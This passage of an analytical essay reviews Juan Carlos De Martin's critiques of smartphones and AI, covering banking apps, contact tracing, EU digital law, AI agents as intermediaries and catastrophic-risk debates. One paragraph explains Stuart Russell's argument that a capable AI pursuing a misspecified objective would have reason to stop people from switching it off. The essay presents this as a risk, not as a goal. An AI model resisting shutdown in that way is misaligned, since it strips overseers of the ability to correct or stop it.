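De Martin also calls the phone opaque and unfaithful. It records where its owner is, whether the owner is walking or climbing stairs, how bright the room is, which apps are open and whether a hospital is nearby. Few people know this, and nobody can foresee what companies might do with the data many years from now. His last objection is that, although users get some benefit, the data flow to Apple, Google and the few apps on which people spend most of their time.

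De Martin weakens the case about opacity by overreaching. In the interview he refers to the microphone that listens to conversations in order to send personalised advertising, but when Gravino asks whether this really happens, he says only that it is possible. Researchers at Northeastern University examined more than 17,000 Android apps in 2018 and found none secretly recording sound for advertisers, although some sent recordings of the screen to other companies. Location and browsing data are enough to make advertisements uncannily accurate, and the documented data collection is serious enough to support his argument.

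Improving phones could resolve the objections about opacity and corporate control, but not those about necessity and fragility. De Martin told Gravino that even a transparent and faithful device must not become a compulsory extension of the body. His aims of making phones better and keeping them optional are in some tension, because the more trustworthy phones become, the more easily a ministry or a bank can justify requiring one.

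### A bank transfer and a tracing app

De Martin lists banking among the things that now tend to need a phone. Since September 2019, European payment rules have required banks to check the identity of a customer making an online transfer with two independent elements, such as a password and something the customer possesses, and many banks chose their own app as the second element. They publish it only for iOS and Android, because other systems have too few users to justify the expense, and the customer normally needs an Apple or Google account to download it. Some apps also refuse to run if Google hasn't certified the phone's software, so a person who has installed an independent system can get locked out of online banking. When an old phone stops receiving updates, the bank eventually drops support and the customer has to buy another.

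A cheap device that generates codes would satisfy the payment rules, which don't mention Apple or Google, and some banks still hand out such devices. Legislators wrote a rule about security, but banks complied in the way that suited them, which left customers needing the approval of one of these two American companies.

In the book De Martin uses a more dramatic case, the contact-tracing apps of 2020. Phones running these apps exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, so that the apps could later warn anyone who had been near an infected person. Some governments wanted to collect the contacts on a central server, where health authorities could study them. Others preferred to have each phone match the codes itself. Apple prevented ordinary apps from using Bluetooth continuously in the background, so a national app would work badly on iPhones without Apple's help. In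 April 2020 Apple and Google announced a joint system that solved the problem, but only for apps in which the phones did the matching. Germany switched to that design within weeks. France asked Apple to relax the restriction, without success, and launched a centralised app anyway. Britain dropped its centralised app after it detected very few iPhones in a trial.

La Civiltà Cattolica finds it disconcerting that Apple and Google told governments they would set the rules themselves. De Petra praises the book for accurately describing how the companies in effect obstructed apps that could have saved many lives. Evidence from England and Wales, at least, suggests otherwise. Their second app used the companies' system, and Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app had prevented hundreds of thousands of infections in three months.

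The companies' design was also better for privacy, and the European Parliament called for decentralised storage a week after they announced it, so elected representatives might well have made the same decision. De Martin's complaint still holds, because it is about who had the authority to decide, and two companies could overrule the elected government of France on a question of public health. But two of his aims conflict in this case. Casilli quotes the book's call for a technology as fully under the user's control as possible, while La Civiltà Cattolica describes the same proposals as a way to give institutions more control. In 2020, giving a government the control it wanted would have let it learn more about its citizens.

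### His remedies and European law

The book ends with a twenty-point manifesto. De Martin's central demand, which comes before the points about the phone, is that people must be able to carry out any activity without a personal machine of any kind. He wants the law to recognise this explicitly for all dealings with the state and all essential private activities. Other remedies concern the phone itself, and he told Gravino that small changes would hardly hurt users or the "masters". He cited the Fairphone, a Dutch phone with replaceable parts, as an existing model.

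| What De Martin wants | Who would have to act | What European law requires |
|---|---|---|
| A right to live without a smartphone or similar device | Legislators | No general right |
| Another way to reach every public and essential service | Public bodies, banks and other providers | Only in particular cases, such as digital identity |
| An open market for apps | Legislators | Yes, since March 2024 |
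| Simpler ways to disconnect the phone and switch off its microphone | Engineers and manufacturers | No specific switch |
| Replaceable parts and a longer life | Engineers and manufacturers | Partly, since June 2025 |
| Open-source operating systems | Engineers and manufacturers | No |

He asks less of users. He wants them to understand what the device does, because he thinks public awareness has to come before change. He uses a smartphone himself and says he couldn't do without it, but he has turned off every notification because he decided they "are evil".

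Some of this was already becoming law. De Martin wrote a chapter on the European Union's digital policies for the encyclopaedia publisher Treccani in 2023, when several of the main rules began to apply. The Digital Markets Act is the most important of these for his argument. It places special duties on the largest platforms and requires Apple to allow rival app stores. Apple complied in March 2024, but it kept the right to check every app and introduced a fee of 50 cents a year for each installation beyond the first million. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for preventing developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

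De Petra argues that regulation can create a dangerous illusion that regulators govern companies much stronger than themselves, and that it helps only when many people understand what is at stake. Apple's fee is decent evidence for the first claim. But the Act did make Apple open its app store, however grudgingly, which public awareness alone had never done.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to collect it for stated purposes. In principle, this addresses De Martin's worry about unforeseeable uses, but few people read the purposes they accept, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of the rules. La Civiltà Cattolica raises concerns about Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political manipulation and points to the EU's Digital Services Act as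 a response. The Act has applied to platforms generally since February 2024 and requires the largest to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the Act.

Smartphone manufacturers must now supply spare parts for seven years after a model leaves the market and software updates for five. Since 31 July 2026 they must also offer repairs at a reasonable price after the guarantee expires. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people obtain the data their connected products generate and pass it to another company. None of these rules addresses who owns the operating systems.

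The right to do without a phone has made less progress, but more than one might expect. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, but makes its use voluntary and bars services from disadvantaging people who decline it. In June 2023 the Commission also proposed forbidding banks to make identity checks depend on owning a smartphone, as part of a payments law on which negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025. Outside the EU, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva put a right to an offline life into their constitution in June 2023, with 94% in favour. Such a right is hard to fund because each transaction at a counter or on paper costs more as fewer people use these options, and somebody has to decide which private activities are essential enough to justify the expense.

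### How far is he against it?

De Martin chose the title himself, from the beginning, to give readers "a small shock". He also insisted on the subtitle, and says he objects to how companies have configured the smartphone over fifteen years, not to the device itself. Casilli more ingeniously reads "against" as leaning against, like two people holding each other up. De Martin's own explanation is simpler and fits a book that ends with twenty improvements. La Civiltà Cattolica likewise says that he is not putting an invention on trial.

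The title suggests more hostility to the smartphone than the book contains. It also describes De Martin's demands too narrowly, because he would want the right to leave even a better device at home, whereas someone who merely disliked smartphones would be content with the improvement.

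## Artificial intelligence: from the 2017 warnings to the writing of 2025 and 2026

De Martin treats artificial intelligence much as he treats the smartphone, as something that particular companies have built in a particular way and could build differently. He has been less consistent about how powerful the technology might become. In 2017 he asked how humanity could keep the probability of technological catastrophe low enough, and in 2023 he said he would not spend time on the idea of superhuman machines.

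### The warnings of 2017

AI takes up only a few paragraphs of *Università futura*, where De Martin discusses it alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology. He expects large benefits from all three, but thinks their potential risks may be the greatest since the invention of the atomic bomb. He cites the British astronomer Martin Rees as putting the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 50%, but in his 2003 book Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100.

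De Martin describes a recurring fear that robots or computers will develop a will of their own and harm people, or even wipe them out. Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had urged people to take the possibility seriously. De Martin then quotes Floridi, the philosopher of the infosphere, who called for calm. Floridi thought strong AI (AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence) logically possible but not plausible, because nobody knows how to start engineering it and people understand very little about their own brains. De Martin also cites Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who in 2016 asked fellow researchers to study the problems of software already in use rather than hypothetical future ones. He doesn't openly choose a side, but he ends with the calmer one.

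He makes that side's case easier by describing the weaker form of the fear, that machines will acquire a will. Russell's concern is that people will give a very capable machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and that the machine will pursue that objective anyway. Such a machine would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. It would not need consciousness or a brain like ours to do this.

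Autonomous weapons can do harm without strong AI because people program them to. In July 2015, more than a thousand experts and public figures signed an open letter supporting a treaty against offensive autonomous weapons. De Martin calls the treaty necessary, both on ethical grounds and to avoid a disastrous arms race, and he has kept asking for a ban ever since. It would be harder to enforce than the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties he later gives as models, because inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

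His joint research has mostly followed Crawford and Calo's advice. The Politecnico di Torino's publication list includes an audit of discrimination in Italian car insurance and a study of facial analysis systems and Down syndrome, both from 2025, and a 2026 study of gender stereotypes in large language models.

In a column for la Repubblica on 3 November 2017, De Martin (2017) proposed setting the term "artificial intelligence" aside for a moment, because it confuses people and provokes strong emotions. He instead described computers as having recently become much better at tasks of the type "given A, answer B", such as turning speech into text or spotting early melanoma. This is a good plain description, but it makes the technology sound narrower than it is. A language model also works this way. Given the text so far, it produces the next word or part of a word, and repeating this thousands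 of times can produce a computer program or a mathematical proof.

The following month, on 18 December, jurists and representatives of public institutions met at the Politecnico for Nexa's conference on AI. La Stampa reported that they started from the premise that how far intelligent machines may enter people's lives is a question of ethics and rights before technology. By 2023, De Martin was saying that ethics was not enough.

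### Who pays for AI

He said so in a spring 2023 interview, Creatori di futuro's *Chiediamoci quali sono i costi nascosti dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Let's ask what the hidden costs of artificial intelligence are"). The occasion was Biennale Democrazia, a Turin festival held that March, and the interviewer introduces De Martin as vice-rector, a post he left in June.

De Martin said that in 35 to 40 years he had watched digital technologies such as cloud computing and big data arrive in waves, always from Silicon Valley and in the language of marketing. He accepted that AI had made a real jump in the previous ten years, thanks to better algorithms and, above all, more data and computing power. But he thought expectations had become excessive, and gave the example of self-driving cars, which he said might reach the roads in decades or perhaps never. The example was already a poor one,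 because Waymo had been offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

His account of the harms holds up better. Companies need many people to label the data they train their systems on and to correct the results. If Alexa answers correctly, he said, somebody in Madagascar or Albania may have fixed its mistakes, in exhausting and alienating conditions. He also named the effects on employment and the environment, including the use of energy and rare earths. Most of these harms fall on people the user never sees. *Time* had reported that January that Kenyan workers took home less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI.

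De Martin did not want to be wholly negative about AI, and he welcomed software that helps doctors find tumours early. He also said he would not have to accept a technology that starved thousands of people. Most uses of AI fall between these extremes. Judging them requires knowing roughly how much harm they do and who benefits, but he gave no figures.

De Martin said "No" when asked whether AI would ever reach a human level, though he did not think it impossible in principle. His reason, close to Floridi's, was that people still know too little about the brain and consciousness. He agreed with the philosopher John Searle that scientists must first understand how human intelligence works, and that even then they would have only some of what they needed to reproduce it.

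He wanted the law to state that whoever deploys these techniques is responsible for the consequences, a common-sense principle that he thought economic interests were trying to obscure. In his view, ethical guidelines and self-regulation only delay legislation.

He also said that technology, because it is human, is "always reversible", which develops his old argument that the internet is not a natural phenomenon. He was still making that argument in March 2026, when he complained that report after report treats AI as if it were nature, something that simply happens and unfortunately leaves workers without jobs. But people can choose a technology freely and still be unable to undo the choice. De Martin himself, for example, has described how hard it has become to live without a smartphone, and a company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system)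 cannot get them back.

### The computerization of the world

De Martin's short English note *The computerization of the world and international cooperation* (Nexa Center, December 2024) places AI in a longer history. He prefers "computerization of the world" to "digital revolution", a phrase he had often used himself. The process began on 15 February 1946, when the American computer ENIAC was presented to the public, and he divides it into four phases. The first two, as in *Contro lo smartphone*, are the large early machines and the personal computer. The third began in the mid-1990s, when the internet reached the general public and computers started to spread to almost everything else, and the fourth is AI.

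Most people now carry a computer, and a growing share of objects and public spaces contain one. De Martin thinks this changes what an object is. An old refrigerator was passive, its owner could more or less understand it, and only someone in the kitchen could operate it. A connected refrigerator is active, may be hard to understand, and can take instructions from a company on another continent.

He describes the whole process as strongly centralised and mostly for private profit, and thinks AI makes the centralisation worse because it requires huge investments. He calls many countries, including important European ones, "digital colonies" because they don't control the infrastructure that carries, stores and processes their information. He wants each state to develop its own digital capacity. He also wants a binding treaty on AI in warfare, and perhaps UN-level institutions that would pool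 data, skills and computers to work on problems such as climate change.

Bergantino announced the note on Nexa's mailing list in *Nuovo articolo "The computerization of the world and international cooperation"*. Giacomo Tesio, a list member, agreed with most of it but objected to the phrase "computerization of the world". He pointed out that many people will say they have no computer while holding a smartphone. He also argued that nobody is computerizing the whole world. Wild animals and the woods of the Langhe, the hills south of Turin, remain untouched, he said, because those who install computers do so only where they want control. He suggested "cybernetic alienation" instead, though he admitted that readers would need even more background to understand it. Tesio's second objection improves De Martin's argument, since "computerization" doesn't indicate who is doing it or why, and De Martin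 has to add that separately.

De Martin returned to the subject in *Sulla computerizzazione del mondo*, a fourteen-page essay in the philosophy journal *aut aut* in 2025. In 2026 he contributed "L'intelligenza artificiale: Il fatto" ("Artificial intelligence: the fact") to a law book that grew out of a Milan conference of October 2024. In *Introduzione*, Della Morte (2026) explains that he paired technical and legal experts on subjects such as facial recognition, disinformation and military uses because he thinks regulation needs a continuous dialogue between technological "fact" and legal "norm". This division is slightly at odds with De Martin's long-standing argument that such technical facts result from people's decisions.

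### AI agents between users and services

The most detailed recent work on AI with De Martin's name on it is a joint research paper, *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026). It considers what happens when an AI system stands between people and the services they use, an arrangement termed intermediation. De Martin is the third of five authors. The last two work for TIM, Italy's former telephone monopoly, which has a commercial interest in who stands between customers and the internet.

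They use "AI agents" broadly to mean chatbots that answer from what they learned in training, answer engines that also search the web, and agents that carry out tasks such as booking or buying. They compare AI agents with four earlier intermediaries.

| Intermediary | What the user does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses | Names a destination | The existing address |
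| Search engines | Picks from a ranked list | Existing pages |
| Social media | Picks from a feed the platform arranges | Existing posts |
| Super apps such as WeChat | Picks among services the platform admits | A predefined service |
| AI agents | States a goal | Newly generated text or a completed task |

The authors examine each intermediary along six dimensions, including how users choose, whether they can identify sources, who makes money and who sets the rules. They call an intermediary structurally distinct if, on at least one dimension, it introduces something that no earlier one had. AI agents do so on every dimension except governance, which stays much the same, with companies setting the rules alone.

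This test is too easy to pass, because all five intermediaries pass it in the paper's own comparison. The paper acknowledges that search engines also score on four dimensions, and bases its argument instead on two novelties. AI agents generate text that need not match any existing source, and agents that carry out tasks also make the final choice for the user. The first novelty is convincing. The second is partly a matter of degree, since Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button took users straight to a page of Google's choosing more than twenty years ago, although it could not spend their money.

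Rondina and colleagues examine the consequences by asking who benefits, who is in control, whose knowledge the system uses and who represents the people it affects. These questions come from Critical Systems Heuristics, a method for identifying whose interests a design leaves out. They conclude that the people who profit and decide are not the ones who supply the knowledge or bear the burdens. Their review is deliberately selective and concentrates on risks because they think enthusiasts already cover the benefits.

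They have the most evidence about web traffic. Programmers visit Stack Overflow, where they answer one another's questions, less than they did before ChatGPT. Wikipedia partly blames AI for its decline in traffic, and its editions in smaller languages could enter a spiral in which fewer readers lead to fewer contributors and worse articles. Google searches sent about 30% less traffic to a sample of 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Publishers expect a further fall of 43% in three years, though they have reason to be pessimistic. If AI companies keep the readers, the sites that supplied the training material may be unable to afford to produce more.

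The authors reason that if Stack Overflow and Wikipedia suffer, weaker sites will probably suffer at least as much. This doesn't quite follow, because models are unusually good at programming questions, while a weaker site such as a village newspaper may be the only source on last night's council meeting.

They also warn that agents could steer buyers towards sellers who pay, less visibly than search engines do, and that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, could restrict people's access to information and services. They note that most of their evidence concerns chatbots and answer engines, because agents that carry out tasks were still at an early stage. Such agents are spreading quickly. By October 2026 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October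 2026).

### The European AI Act and Italy

In 2023 De Martin praised the proposed AI Act for starting with outright bans on facial recognition in public and on social scoring. He also wanted outright bans on autonomous weapons and some kinds of data collection at work. But he overstated the facial recognition ban, which covered only live use by police and had exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist threats.

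The final law gave him part of what he asked for. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring by both companies and public authorities and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers workers' emotions. It doesn't cover military systems. His principle of responsibility has advanced only partly, through separate legislation. The European Commission withdrew a proposal on liability for AI in 2025, but a new product liability directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product.

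An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. They were mostly due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also bans apps that produce fake nude images. The delay fits De Martin's suspicion that economic interests slow legislation, although the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were also late.

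Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. An earlier version required AI systems for public bodies to run on servers in Italy, but the final text only favours suppliers that keep strategic data in the country. Neither version would do much about what De Martin calls digital colonialism, because American companies can own servers in Italy.

### The claims in late 2026

His "No" to human-level AI looks much less convincing now. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the site Matemáticas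 y sus fronteras.

Neither result shows that a machine has every human ability or bears on whether machines are conscious. But both count against the reason De Martin and Floridi gave. Engineers trained the models on enormous amounts of data without first discovering how mathematicians' brains produce proofs, and they still don't fully understand how the models work. De Martin could reply that he meant machines that resemble human intelligence, not machines that match its results. The prediction could then still be right, but it would be much less useful, since jobs, laws and wars depend on what machines can do.

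His picture of waves that rise and then recede has also weakened. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). That popularity makes scepticism about AI's usefulness harder to sustain, though it doesn't show that AI is good for people, as De Martin would readily say of the smartphone. Nexa's own circle is divided over such scepticism. In *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, posted to the mailing list in May 2026, Beppe (2026) refused to sign an open letter calling for a "realistic" view of AI and described the campaign behind it as a rearguard battle.

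De Martin's argument about concentrated control holds even if AI is highly capable. If AI can do the work of experts, the companies and governments that control it gain more power than they would from a mediocre chatbot. In June 2026, in an episode Rondina and colleagues cite, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and users did not regain access until July. An Italian hospital or ministry that relied on one of these models would have had no say in the decision, which is close to what De Martin means by a digital colony.

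There is some evidence against him here too. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run the models whose weights companies publish. De Martin's co-authors accept that such models let more organisations offer agents, but reply that somebody still stands between the user and the source. That is true, but users who can choose among many intermediaries, or run their own, depend much less on any one of them.

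De Martin's weakest argument is that catastrophic risk is a distraction. Weeks after the 2023 interview, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Executives may have commercial reasons for making their products sound powerful, but that hardly explains why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. People also don't have to be confident that a disaster will happen to prepare for it. De Martin applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons, since he wanted a treaty before armies had deployed them widely.

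Another reason is in his own 2017 book, where he warned that an engineered virus could kill millions of people, by accident or design, and that the biological and digital revolutions affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. An AI system that helps someone make such a virus would be an example of that interaction. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people produce biological weapons. This danger does not require a machine with a will of its own, and companies face it with software already in use, so it falls within what Crawford and Calo asked researchers to study.

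Taking the risk of catastrophe seriously would complicate De Martin's position that every state should have its own digital capacity. If many more governments and companies hold very capable models, more people can misuse them, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Some people who worry about catastrophe would therefore prefer a few closely supervised developers, but De Martin objects to that kind of centralisation. His idea of UN-level institutions with shared computers comes closest to meeting both concerns, but the United States, whose companies own most of the computers, would have to agree to it.
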